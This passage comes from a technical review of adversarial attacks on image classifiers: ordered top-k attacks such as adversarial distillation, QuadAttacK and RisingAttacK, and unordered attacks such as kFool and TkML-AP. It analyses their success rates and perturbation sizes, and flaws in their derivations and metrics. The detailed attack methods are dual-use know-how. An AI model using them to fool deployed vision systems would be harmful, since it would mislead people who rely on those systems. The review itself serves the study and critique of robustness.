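| 10 | 9×30 | 0% | 0.2% | – | 8.18 |
| 10 | 9×100 | 11.8% | 51.2% | 7.82 | 6.14 |
| 10 | 9×1000 | 64.5% | 98.4% | 5.99 | 3.45 |

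For one or two labels, both attacks nearly always succeed, and distillation mainly makes the perturbations smaller. At five labels, the success rates differ with the short search but not with the long one, where distillation's perturbations are still about 38% smaller. At ten labels, the baseline succeeds less often even with 9,000 steps, with a worst-case success rate of 20.4%, compared with 94.3% for distillation.

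The comparison of sizes at ten labels is, if anything, unfair to distillation, because each average includes only successful attempts. Distillation succeeds on many attempts where the baseline fails, and these are presumably harder and need larger changes.

Zhang and Wu ask whether all attack methods would do equally well with unlimited computation. For a single label, they might, since the ℓ2 advantage of distillation shrinks from 45% with the short search to 9% with the long one. For five labels, the advantage rises from 35% to 38%.

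Longer lists also require more visible changes. With the long search, distillation's perturbations have an average ℓ∞ norm of 0.023 for one label and 0.028 for two, both under the usual threshold of 0.031. For ten labels the average is 0.081, which means the most altered pixel value changes by about 21 steps out of 255.

The results on DenseNet-121 are similar, though the baseline does better there, succeeding on 73.7% of five-label lists with the short search, compared with 92.7% for distillation. The exception is AOGNet-12M, where distillation is far ahead for five labels with the short search (46.3% against 10.8%) but not for ten. For ten labels, the baseline succeeds slightly more often with 100 steps per value of $\lambda$ (12.6% against 11.6%), and both exceed 99.8% with 1,000 steps. Distillation's perturbations are still 30% smaller after the long search. So the large gain in success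 rate at ten labels depends on the network, although the abstract presents it as general.

The reimplementation by Paniagua and colleagues is a useful check, although one member of the team, Wu, worked on both papers. They used different pretrained weights, a new sample of 1,000 images and five random lists per image. For five labels and a 9×30 budget, they found these average success rates:

| Network | Hinge loss | Distillation |
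|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.2% | 95.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.7% | 96.9% |
| ViT-B | 10.7% | 45.8% |
| DEiT-S | 22.0% | 72.7% |

The last two are vision transformers, which the original experiments didn't include. Distillation does better on all four networks. The absolute rates changed, though. On ResNet-50, both attacks did about 13 to 14 percentage points better than in the original paper. This may be partly because Paniagua and colleagues reset the optimizer after a few warm-up steps, which they say significantly improved every attack they tested.

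### Why long lists fail

Zhang and Wu report that neither attack worked for most lists of twenty or more labels, even with the long search. The target distribution may be one reason. With twenty targets, the first gets a probability of 0.257 and the twentieth only 0.0009. If the victim's output matches this distribution except that the first two targets are swapped, the KL loss is 0.020. If the last two are swapped instead, it is about 0.00009. Either mistake makes the attack fail, but the loss penalizes the first about 220 times as heavily.

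A smaller $\gamma$ would give the low places more weight but leave less separation between neighbours at the top. Zhang and Wu chose 0.3 empirically and report no results for other values. Later work criticized both their losses on other grounds and dropped hand-designed losses.

### Which targets are hard to reach

The earlier comparison of highest- and lowest-scored targets was part of a larger test on ResNet-50. Zhang and Wu also tried the five labels closest in meaning to the true label and the five furthest from it, again using GloVe. The first row repeats the results for random lists.

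| Five targets | Success at 9×30, hinge loss | Success at 9×30, distillation | ℓ2 at 9×1000, hinge loss | ℓ2 at 9×1000, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.3% | 80.7% | 2.16 | 1.35 |
| Most like the true label | 80% | 96.5% | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| Least like the true label | 27.1% | 77.1% | 2.15 | 1.39 |
| Highest-scored | 93% | 99.9% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Lowest-scored | 13.4% | 68.6% | 2.25 | 1.47 |

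They conclude that targets unlike the true label are harder to reach, but this is true mainly in comparison with similar targets. Dissimilar targets are hardly any harder than random ones. On DenseNet-121, for which the 2019 version gives the figures, distillation succeeds on 92.8% of the least similar lists and 92.7% of the random ones. This is probably because most of the 1,000 classes have little to do with any given photograph, so a random list already consists mainly of dissimilar labels.

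The network's own scores predict how difficult an attack will be better than word meanings do, as expected, since the attack has to change those scores. An attacker who doesn't care exactly which wrong labels appear can save a lot of effort by choosing wrong labels the network already ranks highly.

The extra difficulty of the lowest-scored targets may depend partly on the attack. In the RisingAttacK paper, Paniagua and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer methods and concluded that these targets were no harder than random ones. For five labels on ResNet-50 with 60 steps, QuadAttacK succeeded 99.1% of the time on the lowest-scored labels and 99.7% on random ones. However, it needed a perturbation about 7% larger for the lowest-scored labels than for random ones, and RisingAttacK needed one about 19% larger. For short lists, the lowest-scored targets therefore seem harder, but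 by much less than results from the older attacks suggested.

### What full access can establish

The experiments prove that such inputs exist. For each of the 1,000 images and each random five-label list tried on it, a slight alteration made ResNet-50 return exactly that list. An altered image works no matter who submits it. The perturbation sizes found are upper bounds on the size needed, since a better search could find smaller perturbations.

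A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because a defender who tests a vulnerable system with a short search may mistake it for a robust one. On ResNet-50, distillation reached 0.2% of the ten-label lists with 270 steps and 98.4% with 9,000.

The experiments also don't show whether an attacker without access to a network's internals could find these images. Every step of the attack needs a gradient, and computing it requires white-box access. Zhang and Wu don't test whether the images transfer to other networks. Paniagua and colleagues write that their ordered attacks don't transfer easily between networks, and that attacks with full access are less directly applicable in practice. Zhang and Wu also tested only networks trained normally on unaltered images, so the results don't cover networks hardened against attack.

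Saving the altered image could also weaken the attack. An ordinary image file stores each value at one of 256 levels, and rounding to those levels erases any change smaller than half a step between them. After the long search, distillation's average change per value on ResNet-50 is about 0.6 of a step for five labels and 0.2 of a step for one. Rounding would therefore erase most of a typical one-label perturbation and alter much of a five-label one. An attacker could allow for this during the search, but would probably need a larger perturbation. Zhang and Wu don't describe a rounding step, so their smallest perturbations are best read as measurements of the network's sensitivity.

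## Ordered attacks by constrained optimization

Adversarial distillation replaces the ranking inequalities that define an ordered attack with a probability distribution for the output to match. Two later attacks, QuadAttacK (2023) and RisingAttacK (2025), keep the inequalities as constraints and look for the smallest change that satisfies them. QuadAttacK reaches lists of twenty labels, and RisingAttacK reaches thirty.

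### What the designed distribution demands

In the QuadAttacK paper, Paniagua and colleagues call the older loss functions "sufficient, but not necessary". Matching the designed distribution guarantees the right list, but other outputs can have the right list too.

The difference can be large. With the earlier design for three targets and 1,000 classes, suppose the targets already hold the model's top three places in the right order, each 0.2 logits above the next, and the other 997 classes are tied 0.2 below the third target. The attack has succeeded, but the distillation loss is about 3.9 because the design gives the targets 98% of the probability and the model gives them less than 1%. In the earlier example where the third target was missing and the attack failed, the loss was only 0.27.

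Paniagua and colleagues also object that the designed distribution fixes even the order of the non-target classes, which the attacker doesn't care about. This is true, but it probably makes little difference near the end of the attack, when those classes should share only about 2% of the probability. They also argue that the older losses can disturb an order the attack has already reached.

They illustrate this with five classes and the target list 2, 3, 1. At some step, the network ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right order relative to each other and only need to rise above classes 4 and 5. The hinge loss at this point is

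$$(z_4 - z_2) + (z_4 - z_3) + (z_4 - z_1),$$

which pushes class 4 down and all three targets up with equal strength. No term protects the order of the targets, so the next step might give 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, with the right classes on top in the wrong order.

The equal push would preserve the targets' order if the attacker could set the logits directly, but the attacker changes pixels, and each pixel affects all five logits. Class 1 can therefore overtake the others. The hinge loss then becomes $2(z_1 - z_2)$, which pushes class 1 back down. The mistake wastes steps, which matters most when the budget is small, but the attack can still succeed.

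QuadAttacK writes the whole requirement as $Dz > 0$, where each row of the matrix $D$ compares two logits. For the five-class example, the matrix has these four rows:

| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Requirement | Holds for 4, 2, 3, 5, 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | $z_2 > z_3$ | Yes |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $z_3 > z_1$ | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | $z_1 > z_4$ | No |
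| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | $z_1 > z_5$ | No |

A method that enforces all four rows together has to satisfy the last two while keeping the first two satisfied. For ImageNet, the matrix has 999 rows regardless of the length of the target list.

### QuadAttacK: a quadratic program in feature space

The inequalities are linear in the logits, but the logits depend nonlinearly on the image because only the network's last layer is linear. That layer computes the logits as $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers produce, and $W$ and $b$ are fixed. The inequalities are therefore also linear in $h$. Finding the nearest feature vector that satisfies them means minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints. This is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle reliably.

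Each step of QuadAttacK has three parts:

1. The attack runs the current image through the network to get its features $h$.
2. A solver finds the closest acceptable features $h'$ by minimizing $\|h' - h\|_2^2$ subject to $D(Wh' + b) \geq 0.2$. The 0.2 is a small margin that prevents ties.
3. The attack holds $h'$ fixed and takes one gradient step on the image to reduce $\lambda\|h' - h\|_2 + \|\delta\|_p$, then clips the colour values to the allowed range.

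Suppose for simplicity that the features are the logits themselves, and that classes 1 to 5 have logits 1, 4, 3, 5 and 2, which gives the order 4, 2, 3, 5, 1 from the example. The solver changes the logits to 3, 4, 3.2, 2.8 and 2. It lowers class 4 by 2.2, raises class 1 by 2, and raises class 3 by 0.2 to keep its margin over class 1. It leaves classes 2 and 5 unchanged, whereas the hinge loss would push class 2 up as strongly as class 1.

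Paniagua and colleagues say that this approach removes the need for surrogate losses. I would make a narrower claim, because the distance $\|h' - h\|_2$ is itself a loss, which the attack reduces by gradient steps through the same complicated network.

Like the hinge loss, it reaches zero once the ranking is right, but here the ranking must also satisfy the margin. It differs in the direction of the push, which follows the shortest route through feature space to an acceptable output. The solver can't guarantee that any image near the original has the features $h'$.

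Paniagua and colleagues attribute part of the method's strength to the matrix $W$, which reflects how classes relate. They suggest that if "cat" and "building" have very different features, the program will favor raising one or the other but not both. This doesn't fit their experiments, where the target lists were random and the constraints required every target to be on top, related or not. It is more plausible that $W$ helps because the solver can use it to identify which feature changes raise several targets at once and which raise one at the expense of another.

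### QuadAttacK against distillation

These are the average success rates on random target lists with a single value of $\lambda$ and 60 steps:

| Network | 10 labels, distillation | 10 labels, QuadAttacK | 15 labels, QuadAttacK | 20 labels, QuadAttacK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 25.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.1% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| ViT-B | 0% | 84.8% | 70.6% | 59.6% |
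| DEiT-S | 5.3% | 97.8% | 93.1% | 75.0% |

With this budget, distillation never succeeded on a list of 15 or 20 labels.

QuadAttacK takes more computation per step than distillation because it has to solve a quadratic program each time. On ResNet-50, Paniagua and colleagues measured 2.47 steps per second for QuadAttacK and 32.02 for distillation. Distillation could therefore take about 780 steps in the time QuadAttacK needs for 60, but it would probably still do worse. With 540 steps, spread over nine values of $\lambda$, distillation succeeded on 20.2% of the ten-label lists. In Zhang and Wu's own experiments, it succeeded on 51.2% with 900 steps. On ViT-B, where a QuadAttacK step takes only four times as long as a distillation step, distillation succeeded on 6.9% with 540 steps.

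Given enough time, an attacker could already force a list of ten labels by distillation, so at that length QuadAttacK mainly saves time. At twenty labels, it produces lists that even Zhang and Wu's longest search mostly failed to produce.

QuadAttacK's perturbations are not always smaller than those of distillation, but they were for ten labels on ResNet-50. The average ℓ2 norm after 60 steps was 5.06, compared with 5.21 for distillation. When both attacks tried nine values of $\lambda$, the averages were 1.94 and 4.53. Twenty labels required much larger changes, with an average ℓ2 norm of 7.74 and an average ℓ∞ norm of 0.094, or about 24/255, which is three times the usual visibility threshold.

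Paniagua and colleagues also observed that the targets' scores often end up only slightly apart when the targets are very different from the original predictions. They consider this desirable, since the attack only has to put the targets in the right order. But narrow margins could be a problem for anyone using the image, because rounding its colour values or compressing the file might swap two labels.

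### RisingAttacK: a quadratic program on the image

The smallest change in feature space needn't correspond to the smallest change in the image. RisingAttacK therefore applies the ranking constraints to the image itself. It does this by treating the network as approximately linear near some image $a$, called the anchor:

$$z(x) \approx z(a) + J(x - a)$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per class and one column per colour value. Each row is the gradient of one logit, so it shows how that logit responds to a small change in each of the 150,528 values.

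Computing 1,000 gradients at every step would be slow, so Paniagua and colleagues keep only the scores of the $K$ targets and the $5K$ highest-scoring non-targets, plus one smoothed maximum of the rest. With 20 targets, that makes 121 scores, although they report 101.

The smoothed maximum is a weighted average that gives more weight to higher logits. It can't exceed the true maximum, but it can be far below it. If one of the 880 remaining classes has a logit of 3 and the others have 0, the smoothed maximum is about 0.07. The explicitly listed non-targets reduce this risk, because at the anchor they all score at least as high as every class in the average.

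The shortened constraints also require the entire list of scores to be in decreasing order. The last target must score above the highest non-target, which must score above the second-highest non-target, and so on. An attack only needs the last target to score above every non-target. The QuadAttacK paper found the same fault in distillation. It is milder in RisingAttacK because the method takes the order of the non-targets from the network's current output and updates it during the attack.

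The remaining problem has few constraints but 150,528 unknowns. The attack reduces their number with a singular value decomposition. Let $A$, which the paper calls the adversarial Jacobian, be the matrix that shows how each colour value affects each ranking constraint. Its decomposition is $A = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$, the right singular vectors that give the attack its name, are orthogonal patterns the size of the image. The numbers in $\Sigma$ show how strongly each pattern affects the constraints.

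With 20 targets, there are 120 constraints and at most 120 patterns that affect them. Any change orthogonal to all these patterns makes the perturbation larger without changing the linearized ranking. The smallest solution is therefore a weighted sum of the patterns, and the attack has to find only 120 weights.

The patterns span the same space as the gradients of the logit differences, and every step of an ordinary gradient attack is also a weighted sum of logit gradients. This decomposition, which the paper presents as an explicit account of what adversarial perturbations consist of, is therefore less distinctive than it sounds. RisingAttacK contributes a different way of choosing the weights.

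RisingAttacK tends to change a few colour values by extreme amounts, so it also caps the largest 0.5% of changes, about 750 values, at the 99.5th percentile. This cap directly lowers the ℓ∞ norm, which may explain part of RisingAttacK's advantage on that measure.

The attack also switches anchors. It starts with the current altered image as the anchor, which lets it move quickly toward the target ranking. After reaching the ranking, it uses the original image as the anchor, so that the solver minimizes the total perturbation. If too many steps pass without another success, it switches back to the current altered image.

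### An invalid step in the derivation

The linearized requirement is $A\Delta \leq c$, where $\Delta$ is the change from the anchor, $c$ is a vector of bounds, and the inequality applies to each entry separately. Writing $\Delta$ as $V\varepsilon$ turns this into $U\Sigma\varepsilon \leq c$. The paper then multiplies both sides by $U^\top$ to get

$$\Sigma\varepsilon \leq U^\top c.$$

This is valid for equations but generally not for inequalities, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality and $U^\top$ normally contains negative numbers.

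A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let $A$ be a counterclockwise rotation by 45°, so that $U = A$ while $\Sigma$ and $V$ are identity matrices, and let $c = (-1, 1)$. The two versions of the problem are:

| | First inequality | Second inequality | Is zero change allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)/\sqrt{2} \leq -1$ | $(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)/\sqrt{2} \leq 1$ | No, since 0 is greater than −1 |
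| Rewritten | $\varepsilon_1 \leq 0$ | $\varepsilon_2 \leq \sqrt{2}$ | Yes |

The solution to the rewritten problem is zero, so the attack would not change the image. The correct solution is about (−0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.

The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of signs, since reversing the sign of a column of $U$ and the matching column of $V$ gives an equally valid decomposition of the same matrix. If the software reverses the second pair in this example, solving the rewritten problem gives a change of length 1.41, which satisfies the original inequalities but is 41% longer than necessary.

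Appendix C of the paper doesn't justify the step. It starts with the solution of the rewritten problem and shows how to convert it back into an image. The code's public description, *Ordered Top-K Whitebox Targeted Adversarial Attack* by iVMCL (Wu's laboratory at North Carolina State University), doesn't discuss the step either. An easy repair is to leave the constraint as $U\Sigma\varepsilon \leq c$, which has the same 120 unknowns and 120 inequalities, so the attack keeps its saving in computation.

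The program that produced the results may not follow the printed formulas. The formula for the bounds adds a safety margin that it should subtract, unless the margin is negative. The formulas also linearize the network at the anchor, so whenever the anchor is the original image, every step would solve the same problem and return the same answer.

None of this affects the reported success rates, because the experimenters check whether the network itself returns the target list for each altered image. But the error weakens the paper's theoretical explanation, including its rule for judging which constraints are easy to satisfy. That rule uses the entries of $U^\top c$, whose signs are arbitrary.

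### Results for up to thirty labels

Paniagua and colleagues compared the two newer attacks on four networks, again with 1,000 images. Each cell gives the average success rates after 60 steps, with QuadAttacK first and RisingAttacK second.

| Labels | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% / 99.9% | 100% / 100% | 100.0% / 93.9% | 100% / 97.9% |
| 5 | 99.7% / 95.6% | 100.0% / 99.9% | 99.8% / 57.1% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
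| 10 | 98.7% / 99.4% | 99.9% / 100% | 91.3% / 99.4% | 97.6% / 100.0% |
| 15 | 94.4% / 98.7% | 98.7% / 100% | 84.0% / 99.9% | 97.5% / 100% |
| 20 | 83.4% / 83.1% | 83.4% / 98.1% | 78.3% / 98.6% | 96.1% / 99.6% |
| 25 | 60.2% / 84.2% | 17.3% / 93.7% | 68.7% / 99.4% | 86.4% / 98.5% |
| 30 | 20.8% / 66.4% | 0% / 40.7% | 32.7% / 95.3% | 6.4% / 51.5% |

RisingAttacK has the higher success rate in 20 of the 28 comparisons, and its lead is largest for the longest lists. QuadAttacK is ahead in seven, mostly for lists of one or five labels.

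The fairest comparison of perturbation sizes is for twenty labels on ResNet-50, where the success rates are nearly equal. RisingAttacK's average ℓ2 norm is 3.75, compared with 10.09 for QuadAttacK. Its average ℓ∞ norm is 0.028, just under the usual threshold, compared with 0.108. (The paper's ℓ1 and ℓ2 column labels appear to be swapped. It lists the ℓ1 norm as 3.75 and the ℓ2 norm as 1,101, but an ℓ1 norm can never be smaller than the ℓ2 norm of the same change.)

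A more thorough search might shrink QuadAttacK's perturbations considerably. In the QuadAttacK paper, trying nine values of $\lambda$ reduced the average ℓ2 norm for ten labels on ResNet-50 from 5.06 to 1.94. RisingAttacK's average for ten labels is 2.08, though with different pretrained weights. The nine searches would take about nine times as long as one, so RisingAttacK's advantage is clearest when the attacker has little time.

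RisingAttacK's 57.1% success rate for five labels on ViT-B is odd, since it succeeded on 99.4% of the ten-label lists. The five-label lists were the first five entries of the ten-label lists, apart from replacements when an image's true label was among the targets, so a successful ten-label attack is almost always a successful five-label attack too. An attacker who wanted five labels could run the ten-label attack and succeed about 99% of the time, with an average ℓ2 norm of 1.99 instead of 1.17. Since the five-label lists are reachable, the low rate must come from the attack or its settings. Increasing the number of steps to 30 raised the rate only to 59.8%.

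The earlier finding that a network's lowest-scored labels are the hardest to reach does not always hold for long lists. With thirty labels, RisingAttacK succeeded more often on the lowest-scored labels than on random ones for three of the four networks. On DEiT-B, its success rate was 98.5%, compared with 51.5% for random lists. This may be because an image's lowest-scored labels often resemble each other, so the same change can raise the scores of many of them. The random lists may also have happened to be difficult. All 1,000 images shared the same five lists, so one unusually hard list could lower the average noticeably.

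### A figure of merit that rewards failure

The claim that RisingAttacK "consistently surpasses" QuadAttacK rests on a combined score, which Paniagua and colleagues call a figure of merit. It multiplies the ratio of the success rates by the average ratio of the perturbation sizes:

$$\text{FoM} = \frac{\text{ASR}_R}{\text{ASR}_Q} \cdot \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\ell_1^Q}{\ell_1^R} + \frac{\ell_2^Q}{\ell_2^R} + \frac{\ell_\infty^Q}{\ell_\infty^R}\right)$$

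ASR is the attack success rate, and $R$ and $Q$ stand for RisingAttacK and QuadAttacK. A score above 1 counts as a win for RisingAttacK. The swapped labels don't change the score, because all three norms have equal weight.

For five labels on ViT-B, RisingAttacK succeeds on 57.1% of attempts and QuadAttacK on 99.8%, a ratio of 0.57. QuadAttacK's perturbations are 3.86, 3.13 and 2.25 times as large under the three norms, an average of 3.08. The product of the success ratio and this average is 1.76, so RisingAttacK scores higher despite succeeding much less often. If the perturbation sizes stayed the same, it would still score higher with a success rate of 33%.

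The perturbation sizes aren't comparable here, because RisingAttacK's successes may be the easier attempts. According to the paper, norms are comparable only when success rates are similar, but the figure of merit uses them even when the rates differ.

The score also becomes infinite when QuadAttacK never succeeds. For thirty labels on ResNet-50 with 30 steps, RisingAttacK gets an infinite score for succeeding on 11 of 5,000 attempts (0.22%). The QuadAttacK paper's method was better because it plotted success rate against perturbation size, which lets readers decide how much of one to trade for the other. Comparing perturbation sizes only on attempts where both attacks succeed would also help.

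### Running time and replication

RisingAttacK's lead on long lists requires a lot of computation. With thirty targets, each step needs the gradients of 181 scores. On ViT-B, 60 steps took 43.4 seconds per image, compared with 5.2 seconds for QuadAttacK. On ResNet-50, the times were 17.0 and 3.4 seconds. For a single label, RisingAttacK was faster on all four networks.

QuadAttacK could have run about 500 steps in the time RisingAttacK took on lists of thirty labels with ViT-B, but Paniagua and colleagues don't report a run that long. QuadAttacK's success rate on those lists rose from zero after 30 steps to 32.7% after 60, so it could plausibly rise much further with more steps.

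The results also vary between papers. For twenty labels on ResNet-50 with 60 steps, QuadAttacK succeeded 25.5% of the time in its own paper and 83.4% in the RisingAttacK paper. On DenseNet-121, its success rate was 91.8% in its own paper and 83.4% in the RisingAttacK paper. The two studies used different pretrained weights, images, target lists and starting points for the search, and neither isolates the cause of the differences. The 58-point difference on ResNet-50 is larger than RisingAttacK's 46-point lead over QuadAttacK for thirty labels on the same network, so a ranking of attacks from one set of weights may not hold for another.

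No outside group appears to have published a replication of either attack. Independent tests would help, because Wu is an author of all three papers on ordered attacks discussed so far, and his group also ran the older methods that served as baselines. Others can rerun the two newer attacks with the code that iVMCL released, though the code's to-do list still includes distillation and the hinge loss.

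NC State's press release, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, claims more than the experiments support. It describes RisingAttacK as effective against "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems" and gives the example of hiding a car from an autonomous vehicle. The paper tested the attack on four ImageNet classifiers, with full access to their weights, and did not test it on any driving systems.

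In the same release, Wu said the team was testing the technique on other systems, such as large language models. No results from that work appear to be public as of December 2026. A language model ranks possible next words, so an ordered attack on one makes sense in principle. But RisingAttacK depends on small, continuous changes to its input, and text changes by a whole word or word fragment at a time. A model that also accepts images would be an easier first target.

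## Attacks on the set of top-k labels regardless of order

An unordered attack with five chosen labels out of 1,000 has to satisfy 4,975 comparisons at once, because each chosen label must outscore each of the other 995.

An untargeted top-k attack only has to push the true label out of the top k. With k = 5, this happens as soon as any five wrong labels outscore it. Each group of five wrong labels gives a different set of inequalities, and the attack needs to satisfy only one set. The attacker therefore has to choose which wrong labels to raise, or find a loss that doesn't require choosing.

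### Moving toward several boundaries at once

The kFool attack, from *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020), picks the wrong labels that already score highest. It extends DeepFool, an older attack that treats the network as linear near the current image. The boundary between the true label $y$ and a wrong label $i$ lies where their logits, $z_y$ and $z_i$, are equal. If $w_i$ is the gradient of $z_y - z_i$ with respect to the image, the distance to that boundary is about $d_i = (z_y - z_i)/\|w_i\|$. DeepFool steps to the nearest boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the prediction changes, which usually just swaps the top two labels.

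kFool heads for k boundaries together. Writing $u_i = w_i/\|w_i\|$ for the unit vector that points away from boundary $i$, each step is

$$\delta = -\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\left\|\sum_i u_i\right\|^2}\sum_i u_i.$$

For two boundaries, the direction bisects the angle between the two shortest routes.

Suppose the boundaries are at right angles, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 3. kFool moves 2 units toward each, which puts the image 1 unit past the first boundary and 1 unit short of the second. On an exactly linear classifier, the published algorithm would then stall because the signed distances sum to zero. Real networks are nonlinear, so it normally keeps moving. Crossing both boundaries along this diagonal takes a perturbation of length 4.24, while going straight to the corner where they meet takes one of length 3.16. kFool is thus a fast approximation that doesn't find the smallest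 perturbation even in this simple case.

The experiments show the same trade-off. On ImageNet with k = 5, kFool took 0.68 seconds per image, compared with 33.3 seconds for Zhang and Wu's extension of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both succeeded on more than 99.8% of images, but kFool's perturbations were about twice as large. A top-5 version of PGD was as fast as kFool but needed perturbations about 16 times as large.

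Removing the label from the top five also takes a larger perturbation than changing the top label. On ResNet-18, kFool's perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm 2.5 times that of DeepFool's and an average ℓ∞ norm 2.75 times as large. For k = 3 on two datasets of smaller images, the ratios were between 2.0 and 2.7. These larger perturbations rarely push the label much further down than the chosen k requires. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, an attack built for k = 3 pushed the label out of the top five only 5.0% of the time.

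Tursynbek and colleagues also looked for a single perturbation that works on most images. Their algorithm goes through 10,000 training images, adds a kFool step whenever the current perturbation fails on one, and clips every value to 10/255. They tested the final perturbation on 40,000 other images. With k = 3, it removed the network's original top label from the top three for 67.2% of images on ResNet-18, 73.2% on VGG-16 and 85.5% on MobileNetV2.

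An ordinary universal perturbation, built only to change the top label, reached 66.0%, 68.8% and 80.3%, so designing for the top three added only one to five percentage points. The gain is probably small because a universal perturbation uses its whole allowance on every image and so often moves the image well past the first decision boundary. The perturbations worked less well on networks they weren't built for, with success rates between 15.0% and 42.1%.

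### Images with several true labels

The labels person, car and traffic light may all be correct for one street photograph. Multi-label classifiers usually score each label separately from 0 to 1, so several labels can score highly at once. *T$_k$ML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) attacks systems that output the k labels with the highest scores.

Sorting gets in the way of an optimizer, because a label's effect on the loss jumps when it enters or leaves the top k. Hu and colleagues avoid the sort by rewriting the sum of the k largest scores as the solution of a small minimization problem. If $f_j$ is the score of label $j$ and $T_k$ is that sum, then

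$$T_k = \min_\lambda \Big( \sum_j \max(0, f_j - \lambda) + k\lambda \Big).$$

For the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 with k = 2, any $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.7 gives the correct top-2 sum, 1.6, and any other value gives a larger result.

For a chosen set of labels $S$, the loss is the sum of the k largest scores minus the sum of the chosen labels' scores. It can't be negative, and it reaches zero when the chosen labels fill the top k. With the identity, it becomes

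$$\min_\lambda\left\{\sum_{j \in S}\max(0, \lambda - f_j) + \sum_{j \notin S}\max(0, f_j - \lambda)\right\}.$$

The value $\lambda$ acts as a movable threshold. The attack raises chosen labels that are below it and lowers other labels that are above it, regardless of the order within either group. If the attacker chooses the two lowest labels in the example, the loss is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ all four labels contribute to it. An older multi-label loss compares only the lowest chosen label with the highest other one, so it moves two labels at a time.

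This difference matters most for long lists and difficult targets. On COCO, an image collection with 80 labels, the new loss placed the ten lowest-scored wrong labels in the top ten 73.1% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the older loss, though its perturbations were 4% larger. For three randomly chosen labels, both losses succeeded on nearly every image.

The untargeted version compares the highest-scoring true label with the labels below rank k. Only the label at rank k + 1 strictly matters, but Hu and colleagues average the gap over all the lower labels, again to avoid sorting. With k = 3 on COCO, the average covers 77 labels. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 test images, while an adapted version of kFool succeeded on 61.4% with perturbations 11 times as large. The adaptation may explain part of kFool's poor result, because kFool raises the highest-scoring competitors of one true label,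 and in these images many of those competitors are also true labels.

Again, an attack built for one value of k often failed at larger values. The untargeted attack built for k = 3 succeeded on 26.5% of COCO images at k = 5 and on 3.9% at k = 10.

The success criterion for Hu and colleagues' untargeted attack is unclear, as it is for Reza and colleagues' black-box attack. Hu and colleagues say they want every true label out of the top k, but their published algorithm stops as soon as neither the set of true labels nor the top-k set contains the other. For a photograph of a person, a dog and a car, it would stop at the output "person, dog, cat", even though two true labels remain. If the experiments used this rule, the attack had an easier task than described, especially on COCO, where images have 3.67 true labels on average.

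### The true label's rank as a measure of strength

A success rate at one cutoff also doesn't show how far the true label fell. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022, a different team from Zhang and Wu) therefore reports the true label's rank after the attack. For a single image, this rank shows whether the attack succeeded for each k.

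They also propose a loss that pushes the rank as low as possible. It takes the cross-entropy on the true label and subtracts the average cross-entropy over all $K$ classes:

$$L = -\log p_y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c$$

Substituting the softmax formula cancels the shared normalizing term and leaves $L = \bar z - z_y$, the average logit minus the true label's logit. Zhang and colleagues found that the logits of the networks they tested sum to almost zero, so on those networks the "relative cross-entropy" is approximately $-z_y$. The attack lowers $z_y$ and doesn't need to choose which wrong labels replace the true one.

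Their three-class example shows how this differs from the usual losses. The true label A has a logit of 1, B has 0.2 and C has −1.2. The losses push the logits as follows:

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The first two losses favor B, the nearest competitor, which is a quick way to change the top label. The new loss raises B and C equally, regardless of the image's current scores.

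The direction of a cross-entropy attack depends on the softmax temperature, which Hinton and colleagues also use in distillation. A very low temperature gives the Carlini-Wagner direction, and a very high one gives the relative cross-entropy direction. On ResNet-50, raising the temperature from 1 to 8 moved the true label's mean rank from 753 to 999.6 out of 1,000.

The main experiments used 1,000 images and 20 steps, with the same ℓ∞ limit for every loss. They therefore compare the losses more fairly than Zhang and Wu's earlier table of true-label ranks, where perturbation sizes differed. The transfer columns show results on two other networks for perturbations built on ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit.

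| Loss | Mean rank on ResNet-50, 4/255 | Mean rank on ResNet-50, 16/255 | DenseNet-121: mean rank | DenseNet-121: top label changed | Inception-v3: mean rank | Inception-v3: top label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 277 | 391 | 14.8 | 76.5% | 5.5 | 34.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 629 | 753 | 34.2 | 75.4% | 7.5 | 34.8% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72.1 | 75.8% | 13.4 | 36.8% |

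With full access to the model, every loss changed the top label on every image, so the ordinary success rate doesn't distinguish them. The new loss put the true label in last place, even at a perturbation size of 4/255. On DenseNet-121, the three losses changed the top label about equally often, but the new loss pushed the true label roughly five times as far down the ranking as Carlini-Wagner did.

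Zhang and colleagues use these results as evidence against the common belief that attacks which are stronger on the original network transfer worse. They found that attacks with many small steps transfer better than the one-step FGSM when given enough steps. The belief came from experiments that stopped these attacks too early, when they still transferred worse than FGSM.

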